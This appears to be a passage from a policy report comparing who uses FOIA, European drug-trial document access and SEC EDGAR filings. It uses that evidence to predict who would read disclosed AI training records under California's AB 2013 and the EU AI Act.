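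The Judicial Watch figure shows how much one determined organisation can change the mix of plaintiffs. An AI safety group with a few lawyers could have a similar effect on who sues for training records, even if safety researchers filed a tiny share of requests.

Suing has become a less reliable way to get a quick answer. NOTUS cites a *Washington Post* count of at least 26 cases in which agencies told courts that staff cuts had reduced their ability to respond. Lawsuits can also delay other people's requests. The Department of Justice (2025) listed litigation's effect on the processing of requests among the problems it had faced that year. People who can't afford a lawyer may therefore wait longer because others sue.

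### Fees that recover almost nothing

Commercial requesters pay the highest fees under FOIA. Everyone else gets the first 100 pages free, and private individuals also get two free hours of searching. An agency that misses its deadline generally loses the right to charge for the search.

In fiscal 2025 agencies collected $2.5 million in fees, or 0.38% of the $661 million they spent on FOIA. They collected about $1.50 for each request they processed and spent roughly $400. The SEC collected nothing, even though businesses have been its main requesters. Kwoka estimates that agencies recover less than 5% of what commercial requests cost them, according to Newsroom America. Taxpayers therefore cover nearly the whole cost of businesses' research, although the fee categories were supposed to make businesses pay for it.

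Fees don't seem to stop many other requesters either. Agencies closed 0.46% of requests for fee-related reasons, although that figure excludes anyone whom fees deterred from filing. Some of the federal staff surveyed wanted higher fees for large requests, and some wanted to charge the media too.

A private AI developer would have no public funding to cover the cost of answering requests, so it would probably press for fees that reflect that cost. Such fees would most discourage people with many questions and little money, including academics. A law firm could treat them as an ordinary expense of a copyright case.

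### A survey of 330 requesters

*Tale of two requesters*, by Wagner and Cuillier (2024), is the best direct comparison of how different requesters fare. They surveyed 330 people who had filed federal, state or local requests. Respondents came from MuckRock (a nonprofit service that helps people file requests), mailing lists and social media, and agencies' own request logs. They compared 69 commercial requesters and lawyers, whom they called for-profit, with 240 journalists, academics, nonprofit staff and private citizens, whom they called public-interest requesters.

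For-profit requesters reported getting the records they wanted more often. Respondents rated their success on a five-point scale from "never" to "every time", and each step up went with 63% higher odds that the respondent was a for-profit requester, holding the other answers in the model constant. For-profit requesters were also more likely to sue, while public-interest requesters were more likely to file administrative appeals.

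The two groups did not differ significantly in how serious they found delays or fees, which counts against the idea that slow answers mainly hurt the public-interest group. Delay may have frustrated everyone about equally, or the reporters who suffered most may have stopped filing and so never entered the sample. The survey predates the staff cuts of 2025, so the answers might be different now.

Requesters reported their own success, and they may remember refusals better than routine successes. The sample had few commercial requesters, and Wagner and Cuillier acknowledge that the division into two groups is crude, since a lawyer may work for a newspaper and a private citizen may want records purely for personal gain. More seriously, the analysis did not account for what people asked for. A business that orders the same inspection report every month will succeed more often than a reporter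 looking for evidence of misconduct, even if the agency treats them identically.

Businesses would have the same advantage under a right to training records whether they succeed because of who they are or because of what they request. But the remedy depends heavily on which explanation is correct. Giving researchers a cheaper or faster track would achieve little if agencies withhold the records they want.

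### The trade-secret exemption

Public-interest requesters in the survey had significantly more trouble with Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It applies only to material the government obtained from a company or another outside source, which would include any training records an AI developer handed over.

The Supreme Court broadened the exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from food stamps. For decades, many courts had allowed agencies to withhold such information only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to collect information. The newspaper won at trial under the competitive harm test. The department did not appeal, so a grocery trade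 group intervened and took the case to the Supreme Court.

The court rejected the test by six votes to three. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether information could lose its protection without such an assurance.

Under the old test, a developer would have had to explain how a rival could profit from records such as the incident notes on a retired model. Now the developer can begin by showing that it keeps such notes private, as nearly all developers do. Requesters' one remaining argument rests on a 2016 rule that requires agencies to show that they reasonably foresee harm from releasing a record. The *Argus Leader* decision did not settle how that rule applies to trade secrets, because the newspaper made its request before the rule existed.

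Companies can also fight the release of their records. An agency generally has to notify the company and consider its objections before releasing them. If the agency still decides to release the records, the company can sue to stop it, a right the Supreme Court recognised in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Few requesters can match a large AI company's legal budget, and even an unsuccessful suit could delay release until the records were of little use.

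Companies sometimes fail to block disclosure. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, asked the Department of Labor for reports on the race and sex of federal contractors' employees. The department withheld the reports of contractors that objected, but an appeals court ruled in 2025 that the figures were not commercial information. Blutstein's site reported in February 2026 that they were about to be released. It would be much harder to argue that a developer's reward rules are not commercial.

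Exemption 4 made up only 0.68% of all the exemptions that agencies cited in fiscal 2025, but that share greatly understates how much it would withhold from training records. Much of the total comes from immigration files, which contain no company secrets and which agencies redact mainly to protect other people's privacy and law enforcement methods. Three exemptions for those purposes made up 85% of all those cited. Training records would reverse the proportions, because almost every page would be commercial information from a company. The figure also counts each citation equally, whether the agency blacked out a sentence or a thousand pages.

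Partial release, the usual outcome under FOIA, would also be less useful for training records. An immigration file is still useful without an official's name, but a reward rule may be useless without its numbers. The names of public datasets, licence terms and dates of collection would be most likely to survive redaction, and copyright owners could use them. Rival developers and safety researchers would both lose the parts they wanted most, but rivals have other ways to find out, such as hiring the developer's engineers.

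## Who asks for drug trial documents in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, releases company records that the FDA mostly keeps secret. A company that wants to sell a drug sends the regulator a clinical study report on each trial, with the trial's plan, methods and full results. These reports can run to thousands of pages. *Open data 5 years on* (Doshi and Jefferson, 2016) reports that the FDA treats them as confidential commercial information with few exceptions, while the EMA accepts requests for them and doesn't ask why people want them.

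Trial reports resemble training records more closely than anything else covered so far. In both cases, a company writes long technical documents about its own product, and people may come to harm if nobody outside the company checks them. Rival companies have good reasons to read them too. The main difference is that trial reports have standard sections, so a reviewer who has learned to read one can read the next, while AI developers keep records in their own formats. The EMA also already has the trial reports, because companies need its approval. Neither the European Union nor the United States requires AI developers to file their training logs before releasing a model.

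### Two ways to get a trial report

In 2007 researchers at a Danish health research centre asked the European Medicines Agency for the trial reports on two anti-obesity drugs, because they thought published accounts of drug trials were often biased. The agency refused in order to protect the manufacturers' commercial interests, and the researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. The agency changed its position in November 2010. Under its Policy 0043, it now releases trial reports on request once it has decided whether a drug should go on sale.

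People can use the same policy to request almost any other document the agency holds, such as minutes, letters and risk management plans, which describe a drug's known dangers and how the company will monitor them. The agency consults the company that supplied a document, then blacks out personal data and commercially confidential information. Both EU and American law protect commercial interests, but EU law makes an exception when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

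The European Medicines Agency rarely refuses a request outright. Annexes to its annual report (2026) show that in 2025 it released all or part of what people asked for in 309 cases and refused in 14, ten of them on commercial grounds. The figures don't show how much it redacted. Still, they suggest that American agencies' trouble with trade secrets comes partly from American law and practice, and that a law on training records could avoid some of that trouble.

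Under Policy 0070, which took effect in January 2015, the European Medicines Agency proactively publishes anonymised trial reports from new applications on a website, where anyone in the world can read them for non-commercial purposes. The agency stopped publishing at the end of 2018 because it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and then published only reports on COVID-19 medicines until 2023. In 2025 it published 2.4 million pages, nearly 12 times as many as the 207,730 it released on request. The agency's *Key figures in 2025* reports that use of the website rose in 2024 and then levelled off, but doesn't break down the users, so the evidence about who wants these documents comes from the request system.

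### Requests and pages by affiliation

Requesters must state their affiliation, and the European Medicines Agency publishes how many requests each group made and how many pages it received. Ferran and Nevitt (2019), in *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, sorted the 2016 figures into commercial and non-commercial requesters. They counted drug companies, consultants and law firms as commercial, because most of these consultants and lawyers work for the drug industry, and academics, patients, health professionals, nonprofit organisations and public authorities as non-commercial. The table uses the same grouping for the agency's annexes for 2024 (European Medicines Agency, 2025) and 2025. Journalists and a few unclassified requesters are in neither group.

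| | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial share of requests | 76% | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| Commercial share of pages | 45.6% | 51.5% | 65.4% |
| Non-commercial share of requests | 18.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| Non-commercial share of pages | 52.3% | 43.8% | 31.1% |

The commercial share of requests in 2016 was almost the same as the three-quarters Kwoka found at the FDA. The two agencies work under different laws and classify requesters differently, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. But it fits the American and Irish evidence that the type of record largely determines who asks for it.

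Non-commercial requesters made fewer than a fifth of the requests in 2016 but received more than half of the pages. Academics alone received 32%. Ferran and Nevitt suggest that academics were asking for trial reports while companies wanted shorter documents, although they had no figures on what each group requested. Citeline's *EMA Cites EU Data Protection Rules, HQ Relocation For 2020 Transparency Dip* (2021) lends this some support, reporting that risk management plans were the most requested type of document in 2020. A company preparing a generic version of a drug would have an obvious use for the original manufacturer's plan.

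By 2025 the gap between requests and pages had disappeared. Academics were still interested in the documents, as their requests rose from 48 in 2024 to 137 in 2025. The gap may have closed because researchers can now download many newer trial reports, so their largest requests no longer appear in the figures. A rule change also makes the years hard to compare. One of Doshi and Jefferson's requests, filed in 2013, covered sections of 97 trial reports. Since March 2021 the agency has asked people to limit each request to two documents, so anyone who wants ten reports now has to file five requests.

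The page counts also vary a lot from year to year. Nonprofit organisations made 12 of the 520 requests in 2024 and received 21% of the pages, then made seven requests in 2025 and received 0.3%. Some pages released each year were requested in earlier years. The fall in the non-commercial share of pages could therefore come from a few large requests.

Journalists made 28 requests in 2024 (5% of the total) and 11 in 2025 (1.5%). These figures may be too low, since people with more than one job can choose which affiliation to give. Doshi and Jefferson filed nine of their 12 requests as academics and three as journalists.

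The figures for patients give more reason to hope that the public would read training records. Patients and consumers made 6% of the requests to the European Medicines Agency in 2025, presumably not for their own medical files, which the agency doesn't keep. (The agency's *Key figures in 2024* ranks them second only to the drug industry that year, but the agency's annex puts consultants, academics and law firms ahead of them.) But a person taking a drug has a strong reason to learn about its side effects, and few chatbot users would care as much about the chatbot's reward rules.

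### What a few researchers found

The best-known use of the request system concerns Tamiflu, a flu drug made by Roche. Before the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of it, and health authorities expected it to prevent complications and keep people out of hospital. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most claims of these benefits to one 2003 analysis of ten trials, all run by the manufacturer. The FDA had seen the same trials and concluded that they did not show a reduction in complications.

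Doshi and colleagues were updating a review for Cochrane, an international network of researchers who assess medical evidence. In December 2009 Roche publicly promised to release full reports on the ten trials "within the coming days". Over the next year and a half it supplied about 3,200 pages and gave a series of reasons for withholding the rest. It offered access if the researchers signed a contract to keep the data, and the contract's existence, secret. Later it told them they already had all the detail they needed.

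In January 2011 the researchers asked the EMA instead. Within 17 weeks they had 16 unredacted trial reports totaling 25,453 pages. They found serious adverse events in trials whose published papers had reported none. They also used regulators' reviews and leaked documents, and concluded that the available evidence did not support the earlier claims about the drug's effectiveness. In 2014 they published the first Cochrane review to draw on all the relevant full trial reports for a drug.

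The agency could not supply everything they wanted. It had never received full reports on at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it hadn't asked Roche for them. FOIA has the same limit, as *Forsham* showed. If people could inspect only the training records that a regulator had collected, how much they could learn would depend on what the regulator had asked for.

Another example is a 2010 study of the antidepressant reboxetine, described by Ferran and Nevitt. Eyding and colleagues compared published trials with the companies' own reports and other regulatory documents. The published data overstated the drug's benefit over a placebo by up to 115% and its benefit over a common class of antidepressants by up to 23%, and understated its harms. The study came out shortly before the EMA's request policy began, so its findings didn't result from that policy, but they are evidence of what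 full records can reveal.

Some of the most useful material is in the narratives, short accounts of what happened to individual patients. In trials of duloxetine, a drug tested for depression and incontinence, the summary tables reduced each event to a standard code, so one patient's "nervous breakdown" became "mental disorder". In the incontinence trials, five patients had eight adverse events that appeared only in the narratives. A 2017 review found that most trial reports published under Policy 0070 had their narratives completely blacked out, although the agency's guidance called for anonymising them. A published set of AI training records could have the same weakness if it kept the benchmark scores and left out the incident notes.

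These cases don't show how often requests lead to important findings. Ferran and Nevitt reviewed 13 academic studies, most of which changed the conclusions about a drug, but they called the studies a selective sample. Drug companies have also disputed some of the methods. Nobody has counted the requests that produced nothing of interest.

Even so, the Tamiflu case shows why a group's share of requests is a poor measure of how valuable its use of the documents is. In its figures, the agency counts the researchers' first Tamiflu request the same as a consultant's request for a rival's risk management plan. Page counts are only slightly better, because unread pages have no value. What people do with the documents matters more. The Cochrane group published its findings, so every government with a stockpile could use them, while a company that studies a competitor's documents usually keeps what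 it learns to itself. Commercial use can also benefit the public, for instance by helping a cheaper generic drug reach the market.

A right to inspect training records could therefore be worthwhile even if safety researchers made only 1% or 2% of the requests. At least a few people using it would need the skill and patience to find something, and it would help if they knew where to look. The Tamiflu researchers had a specific claim to test and knew that the FDA disagreed with it. Someone searching training logs for unintended aims would often have much less information to guide the search.

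### Why so few researchers ask

Doshi and Jefferson later faced longer waits. They tracked their 12 requests for trial data and related documents, made between January 2011 and May 2015. The agency initially refused four, then allowed three of those on appeal after another three to 33 weeks. Ten requests needed extra correspondence, often to work out what the agency held. Nine of the 12 were complete by June 2015, after a median of 43 weeks. The slowest, about two pandemic flu vaccines, took 186 weeks.

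The agency also began to release documents in smaller batches. The first Tamiflu request came in four batches that averaged 6,363 pages. A later request, about two vaccines and an antiviral drug, had produced 22 batches averaging 289 pages and was still unfinished after almost a year. The researchers had to reassemble reports that were split across files, and had 15 working days to challenge the redactions in each batch. They struggled to keep up, and at one point lost data. Another researcher complained to the European Ombudsman that the agency was releasing trial reports too slowly. The Ombudsman's *Decision in case 1602/2016/JAS* found the time reasonable because the request covered tens of thousands of pages.

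Doshi and Jefferson's 12 requests are too few to show how long the average requester waits, and they were probably larger than most. But the two knew the system well and judged that eight had fully succeeded, so newcomers would probably do worse. An answer after 43 weeks is still useful for drugs that stay on the market for decades. An AI developer might have replaced the model by then, though the answer could still help if the developer kept the same reward rules for the next model.

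Most people who review medical evidence have never tried to get drug trial documents from regulators or companies. Of the 7,181 Cochrane authors invited to take a 2016 survey about regulatory documents, 156 replied. Only 10% of those who replied, about 16 people, had used such documents or asked a company or regulator for them. Another 5% had considered it. The 2% response rate is too low to give a reliable figure for all Cochrane authors, and people who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply. If so, the true share was below 10%. Publication under Policy 0070 was also only beginning at the time of the survey, so more authors may use trial reports now.

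Lack of knowledge seems to have been as big an obstacle as delay. Only 12% of respondents said they knew where to find regulatory information about trials, and 32% had no understanding of what companies submit to regulators. Among those who had used or requested the documents, 80% thought Cochrane reviews should include them, compared with 32% of those who had never considered doing so. AI safety researchers would be better prepared in one respect, since many of them train models themselves, but they would still need to find out what a particular developer records and what it calls its files. Doshi and Jefferson had the same problem with trials, which can have up to four different names or numbers, and recommended a public list of everything the agency holds.

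### How the agency rations its time

In 2010 five staff at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) handled document requests alongside their other work. By late 2013 the agency had a full-time team of 12, but demand kept growing and it began to limit what people could ask for. Its *Guide on access to unpublished documents* (2014), last revised in March 2025, sets out the current rules.

When the team is at full capacity, it processes one request at a time from each requester and puts the rest on hold. People who give the same employer or affiliation share a queue. The agency also looks for requesters who split their requests between several names, and groups linked requests together. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 1608/2017/MIG*, which the guide quotes, accepted this system as a fair alternative to refusing requests. The system stops a large company from taking up all of the team's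 time, but it also slows down the most active public-interest users. One organisation that publishes reviews of medicines told the Ombudsman that it had filed 142 requests between 2005 and 2010. Academics whose only connection is working at the same university could also have to wait for each other.

In March 2021, alongside the two-document limit, the agency imposed a maximum of five requests per requester or affiliation. It dropped that maximum in April 2024 but kept the limit on documents. Since moving to Amsterdam, it has also had a general queue for requests it can't start at once. After a complaint about documents on a cattle vaccine, the European Ombudsman (2023) investigated the queue and the limits and found maladministration.

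The general queue still exists and is getting longer. At the end of 2025 the agency had 486 unfinished requests, up from 342 a year earlier, and it had not started work on 421 of them. It closed 475 during the year. Requesters can appeal if they hear nothing within 15 working days, but the 15 days start only when the agency begins processing the request.

The agency tries to handle some safety documents immediately, including risk management plans that are relevant to a current or upcoming decision. This priority depends on the document, so a competitor who asks for such a plan benefits as much as a doctor does. A rule that gave priority to AI incident notes would similarly help both rival developers and safety researchers.

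Since June 2018 the agency has accepted requests only from EU citizens and from people and organisations based in the European Union, with an exception for Northern Ireland. A multinational drug company can easily qualify through a European office, but an academic in another country may have no such connection. Doshi worked in Baltimore and Del Mar in Australia, so under the current rule the Tamiflu group might have had to make its requests through Jefferson, who was based in Rome. Many AI safety researchers work in the United States and Britain, and a European right with the same condition would exclude most of them. They could still use anything published for everyone, as trial documents are under Policy 0070. Drug companies also run platforms that share trial data with researchers whose proposals pass a review.

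The agency may also tell a company who asked for its documents. It used to identify the requester only by a general description, such as "pharmaceutical company" or "law firm". The manufacturer of the drug Zyclara wanted to know which company had requested its latest safety report and complained to the European Ombudsman, who objected to the secrecy. The agency now consults the requester and decides whether revealing the name would harm the requester's commercial interests. *EMA's Revised Approach To Disclosure Of The Parties Who Request Access To Documents*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2018), notes a common assumption that many or most requests come from competitors and suggests that companies might start to make them through third parties.

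An academic may find it harder to stay anonymous under this test than a rival company would, because academics usually have no commercial interest to protect. Data protection law may still keep an individual's name private. Researchers who depend on an AI developer for funding, computing power or a future job might not file a request if the developer could learn their names. A competitor could keep its own name off a request by paying a consultant to file it.

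## Who reads the reports companies file with the US securities regulator

The European Medicines Agency publishes trial reports for everyone but doesn't break down who reads them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offers much better evidence. Publicly traded companies must send it annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of important events such as mergers. Since 1994 the SEC has put these filings on a database called EDGAR, where anyone can read them free without making a request or giving a name. The servers log each download, so researchers can study readers without surveying them, and nobody is left out of the count because an agency delayed or refused a request.

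How people use EDGAR, the regulator's public database of company filings, suggests what might happen if AI developers had to publish training records instead of answering requests for them. The comparison is imperfect because companies write financial reports for investors, while engineers write training logs for each other.

### What the logs reveal about a reader

The SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015) cover January 2003 to June 2017 and May 2020 to June 2025. The logs for the period in between are no longer available. The main studies use the older set, so they describe readers who did not yet have language models that could summarise long reports.

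Each entry in the older logs gives the time, the document and the visitor's internet address. The SEC replaces the last of the address's four parts with a code that stays the same on every visit, so researchers can follow one address for years without knowing exactly which address it is.

Ariannezhad, Yahya and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Financial Information Seeking Behavior from User Interactions with Company Filings*, counted 50.2 million users over 14 years. More than half visited only once, while the most active 10% made about three-quarters of all visits. Half of these frequent users looked at six companies or fewer. These are rough counts of people, because someone who reads at home and at work has two internet addresses and a whole office may share one.

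Researchers identify readers by looking up who owns their internet addresses in the registry of American addresses. Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2020), in *Information Flows among Rivals and Corporate Investment*, matched the owners to the names of listed companies by hand. They then checked historical records and dropped the years in which an address had belonged to someone else. Because the SEC hides the last part of each address, they could identify a company only if it owned a whole block of 256. The 579 companies they identified were mostly large, with median assets of $2.3 billion, compared with $622 million for listed companies generally.

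A freelance journalist working from home would appear in the EDGAR logs only as a customer of a broadband company. Large organisations are easier to find. Crane, Crotty and Umar (2018), in *Do Hedge Funds Profit from Public Information?*, cite studies that identified the US tax authority, the Federal Reserve and stock analysts. Bernard and colleagues mention nonprofit groups only as a subject for future work. The logs are therefore good evidence about companies and investment funds, but not about reporters and campaigners.

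*Who Uses Financial Statements?* (Drake, Quinn and Thornock, 2017) compares downloads of financial statements by ZIP code, which avoids the need for users' names. Downloads were higher in areas with more college graduates, more accounting and finance jobs and more investment income. They were lower in areas with more retirees, unemployed workers or households with children. Education explained more of the variation than income did. The study compares areas, not individuals, but it suggests that free publication reaches some groups far more than others.

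### Few people and many programs

Very few people open a typical annual report when it comes out. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, Loughran and McDonald (2017) studied EDGAR logs from 2003 to 2012 and found that the average listed company's report attracted 28.4 requests on the day of filing and the day after. Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (2018) cites the same research as showing that the median company had nine requests on the filing date.

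Loughran and McDonald concluded that investors generally don't do fundamental research on shares. That probably goes too far, because many professionals read the same reports on paid services such as Bloomberg terminals, and others get them from the company's website. Still, nine readers is very few for a document that could affect anyone who owns the shares. A famous AI developer's training records would certainly attract more than that in the first days, but a small developer's might attract almost none.

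Counting people also means removing the programs that download filings in bulk, and researchers disagree about how to identify them. Loughran and McDonald treated any address with more than 50 requests in a day as a program. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, did so only if the address requested filings from more than 50 different companies in a day or was labelled in the logs as a web crawler. A lawyer who opens 60 old filings from one company in a day would count as a program under the first rule but not the second. Ryans, in *Using the EDGAR log file data set*, compared three methods and found that they agreed on 96% of users, but could differ by up to 27% for sample annual reports.

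Under Cao and colleagues' rule, programs made 39% of the downloads of annual and quarterly reports in 2003, 78% in 2016 and 92% in the first half of 2017. These percentages imply that the remaining downloads also rose, from about 0.6 million in 2003 to 47 million in 2016, although some of these probably came from programs that stayed under the rule's limit. The stricter rule would classify almost all recent downloads as automated.

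Cao and colleagues also list the 20 institutional investors that downloaded the most filings by machine. Five of the top ten are hedge funds that trade using mathematical models, led by Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, and the other five are banks. But the 20 together made only about 2.5 million automated downloads from 2004 to 2016, compared with 165 million by all programs in 2016 alone. The owners of most of the programs are therefore unknown. Some may be data vendors, similar to the information resellers that use FOIA, and their customers would not appear in the EDGAR logs.

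Companies have started to write their filings with automated readers in mind. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in financial documents, and investors built it into their software. Companies whose filings had many automated readers then used fewer of the listed words, but did not cut back on negative words from an older, general dictionary. An AI developer that expected outsiders to search its incident notes for "deception" could likewise choose a milder word, and a simple search would miss the incident.

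### Companies that read their rivals' filings

Bernard and colleagues paired each of their 579 companies with every listed company that sold similar products, judging similarity by the product descriptions in annual reports. For each pair, they counted how many of the rival's filings the company downloaded each year. This gave them 252,370 yearly counts between 2004 and 2015.

On average, a company downloaded about one filing per rival per year, but in at least three-quarters of cases it downloaded none of a rival's filings that year. The product categories were broad, so most of the "rivals" were minor competitors. Companies in the sample had an average of about 64 rivals, so the average company downloaded roughly 70 of its rivals' filings a year. Companies downloaded more filings from market leaders and from rivals whose products most resembled their own.

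Companies also read more of their rivals' filings when they had good opportunities to invest. From 2011 a budget crisis in Washington reduced the work that government contractors could expect, and their downloads of rivals' filings fell by about 59% relative to other companies. Cuts in import tariffs, which exposed American manufacturers to more foreign competition, reduced the manufacturers' downloads by about 13%.

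Companies that downloaded more of another company's filings were more likely to buy it in the following year. Each increase of one standard deviation in downloads, or between four and five filings a year, went with 55% to 61% higher odds of a purchase. However, the average chance of a purchase was only about 0.04%, so even heavy readers seldom bought the company they were reading about. Companies that read a listed company's filings were also more likely to buy a private company in the same industry, presumably because private companies publish little about themselves.

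Companies that read more about a rival later moved their spending on equipment and research closer to the rival's, while their products became less alike. The finding on research spending is less reliable because it depends partly on a few extreme values. An AI developer might similarly use a competitor's training records to judge how much to spend on data licences and to find a kind of model the competitor was neglecting.

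The study presents convincing evidence that companies read rivals' mandatory disclosures, but its evidence about the effects of that reading is less convincing. A company that already plans to buy a rival will read the rival's filings to prepare, and downloads peaked in the month the buyer announced the deal. Some of the visitors may also have been employees trading shares for themselves. But the count misses any filings that companies read through paid services or from addresses the researchers could not identify.

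### The advantage of money and machines

Investment firms, which must report their shareholdings every quarter, provide stronger evidence that publishing information can hurt the company that discloses it. In a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, Sean Cao and three other professors summarise their study of firms that copy each other's trades. Two firms may buy the same shares by coincidence, so the professors compared firms that had opened a competitor's report with firms that had not. Firms that had opened the report followed the competitor's trades about 22% more closely.

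The trades that copiers chose outperformed the competitor's other disclosed trades by 5.5% a year after adjustment for risk. Copiers who did more research earned more and did more damage to the firm they copied, especially if that firm was still building up its holdings. Automated copiers tended to do less damage. These findings lend some support to xAI's complaint that disclosure gives rivals a roadmap, but the damage was smaller once a firm had finished buying. Disclosing the records of an AI model already on sale might likewise do less damage, unless the developer was using the same methods for its next model.

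Crane and colleagues studied 557 hedge funds, about two-thirds of which opened at least one filing in a given month. After adjustment for risk, those funds earned returns about 1.5% a year higher in the following month than the rest. Better funds may read more filings, so the researchers also compared each fund with itself at other times, and the difference shrank to 0.94% a year. The 7% of funds that used programs to gather filings in bulk did not account for the result. The funds seemed to profit mainly by combining the filings with private information. One institutional investor told the researchers that it had used the download logs to develop trading strategies, much as Merck used FOIA to watch other people's requests.

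Programs also make skilled staff more productive. In *Human Information Production in the Machine Age*, Du, Liu and Wang (2022) found that 122 of 2,022 investment companies had begun to download filings systematically by machine. Afterwards, their employees downloaded 19.4% more filings themselves and researched twice as many of the companies in their portfolios. They shifted their attention towards businesses that are hard to value from standard figures, such as conglomerates and companies with a lot of research or other intangible assets.

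If developers published their training records, a safety researcher could open them on the same day as a rival developer, instead of waiting 43 weeks, as Doshi and Jefferson typically did for drug trial documents. Patience and lawyers would matter much less. But the rival would still have advantages, because it could collect every new file automatically and give it to engineers who already knew what to look for and could test what they read against their own unpublished experiments.

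But well-funded readers miss things. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* describes research that found that changes in the wording of annual reports predicted later share returns, even though every investor could have compared the reports. The researchers got the download logs through a FOIA request. A small group with a good question can find something new in documents that thousands of programs have already collected.

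### Would technical records attract the same readers?

Investors and corporate buyers read financial filings to help them value companies. Few of them would use a reward rule that way, so the dominance of finance on EDGAR is weak evidence of the mix of people who would read training records. It is not a good reason to expect hedge funds, for example, to be among the main readers.

The evidence about rivals is stronger. Bernard and colleagues found that companies read each other's filings. They had considered that companies might ignore them, because annual reports contain a lot of standard wording, mostly describe the past, and may add little to what a company already knows about its own market. Training records would contain far more of the technical detail that a rival developer wants. The drug industry's requests to the European Medicines Agency also show that companies will seek out technical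 documents, even when they have to wait for them.

Investors might read some training records too. Crane and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Gargano, Rossi and Wermers, which found that hedge funds profited from trading on FDA information available through FOIA. Notes on a failed training run at a listed AI company could be just as valuable to a fund, if they came out soon enough.

The format of the records is a more serious difference. Cao and the other professors studied shareholdings partly because they are easy to compare, whereas industrial companies' business plans are unstructured and hard to analyse. Training logs would be even harder to analyse with the simple programs that sent so many requests to EDGAR's servers in 2017. Language models can now read such material, which helps both safety researchers and competitors, but the competitors own most of the computing power.

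## What California and the European Union make AI developers publish

California and the European Union require AI developers to post a short summary of their training data on their own websites. Listed companies must disclose much more, and they file their reports in a single database where the SEC logs downloads. Only the developers can count visitors to their summaries, so evidence about who reads them comes from people who have quoted one, criticised one or gone to court over the duty to write it.

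### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems, which produce text, images and other content, if they are available to Californians and developers have released or substantially updated them since January 2022. According to Popular AI, the law covers free systems and does not exempt small companies or models that anyone can download. It also covers companies that substantially modify a model. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, urge businesses to check whether they count as developers, because fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) can be enough. The only exemptions are for systems used solely for security and integrity, systems that operate aircraft in US airspace, and national security or military systems available only to federal bodies.

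A court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the 12 topics a developer's summary of its training data must cover. Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets, the types and rough number of data points, the dates the data was collected and first used, and how the data serves the system's purpose. They must disclose whether they bought or licensed the data and whether it includes copyrighted or otherwise protected material, personal information or aggregate consumer information. They must also say whether and why they cleaned or changed the data, and whether they used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

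The list covers only data. A developer might treat a collection of human ratings as a dataset, but could describe it in a few words.

The original bill was stronger. Shen and colleagues traced its passage and found that legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" after critics raised concerns about feasibility and trade secrets. Legislators later let developers give the amount of data in general ranges.

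AB 2013 sets no penalties and names no agency to enforce it. The California attorney general could probably sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. To sue, a private party would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure, so a novelist who lost income because a company trained on her books would not qualify. Shen and colleagues also point out that a full summary could help copyright owners sue, so some developers may decide they risk less by breaking the disclosure law.

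### What the companies posted

OpenAI published a single short document covering its systems. In it, OpenAI lists public data, data obtained through partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data as sources, and says collection began around 2018. Google's statement is also short and covers products from its advertising tools to YouTube and Gemini. Google acknowledges that its datasets "may include or reference" protected material and that some contain personal or consumer information.

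Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's summary the most detailed of the three. It tries to address every topic and gives some information about how the company acquires and processes data. But they judged none of the three specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data, or to prompt companies to change how they train models. They wrote in January 2026, just after the law took effect, and the companies may have added detail since.

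xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, posted its summary on December 30, 2025, one day after suing to block the law. It too names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Popular AI's link to the summary leads to xAI's general framework for managing AI risks, so the company appears to have put the training data disclosure inside a longer document about something else. AB 2013 does not forbid this, because it sets no format. Someone who wanted to compare four developers would have to find four differently organised documents first.

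### Europe's standard form

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The European Commission released a template for the summary in July 2025, and the duty began in August. Providers of models that were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

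| | California's AB 2013 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | August 2, 2025, for new models |
| Format | Twelve topics in any form | Standard template |
| Public enforcement | Probably the state attorney general | European Commission, with fines from August 2026 |
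| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Private lawsuits | Possible for people who lost money because of the missing disclosure | No explicit right in the act |

The template asks for the names of large public datasets and a list of the web domains from which the developer took the most content. The list must cover the top 10% of domains, with a lower threshold for small companies. A newspaper could check the list for its own website, but a novelist could not use it to look up a book. A small blog would probably not be listed, whether or not the developer had copied it.

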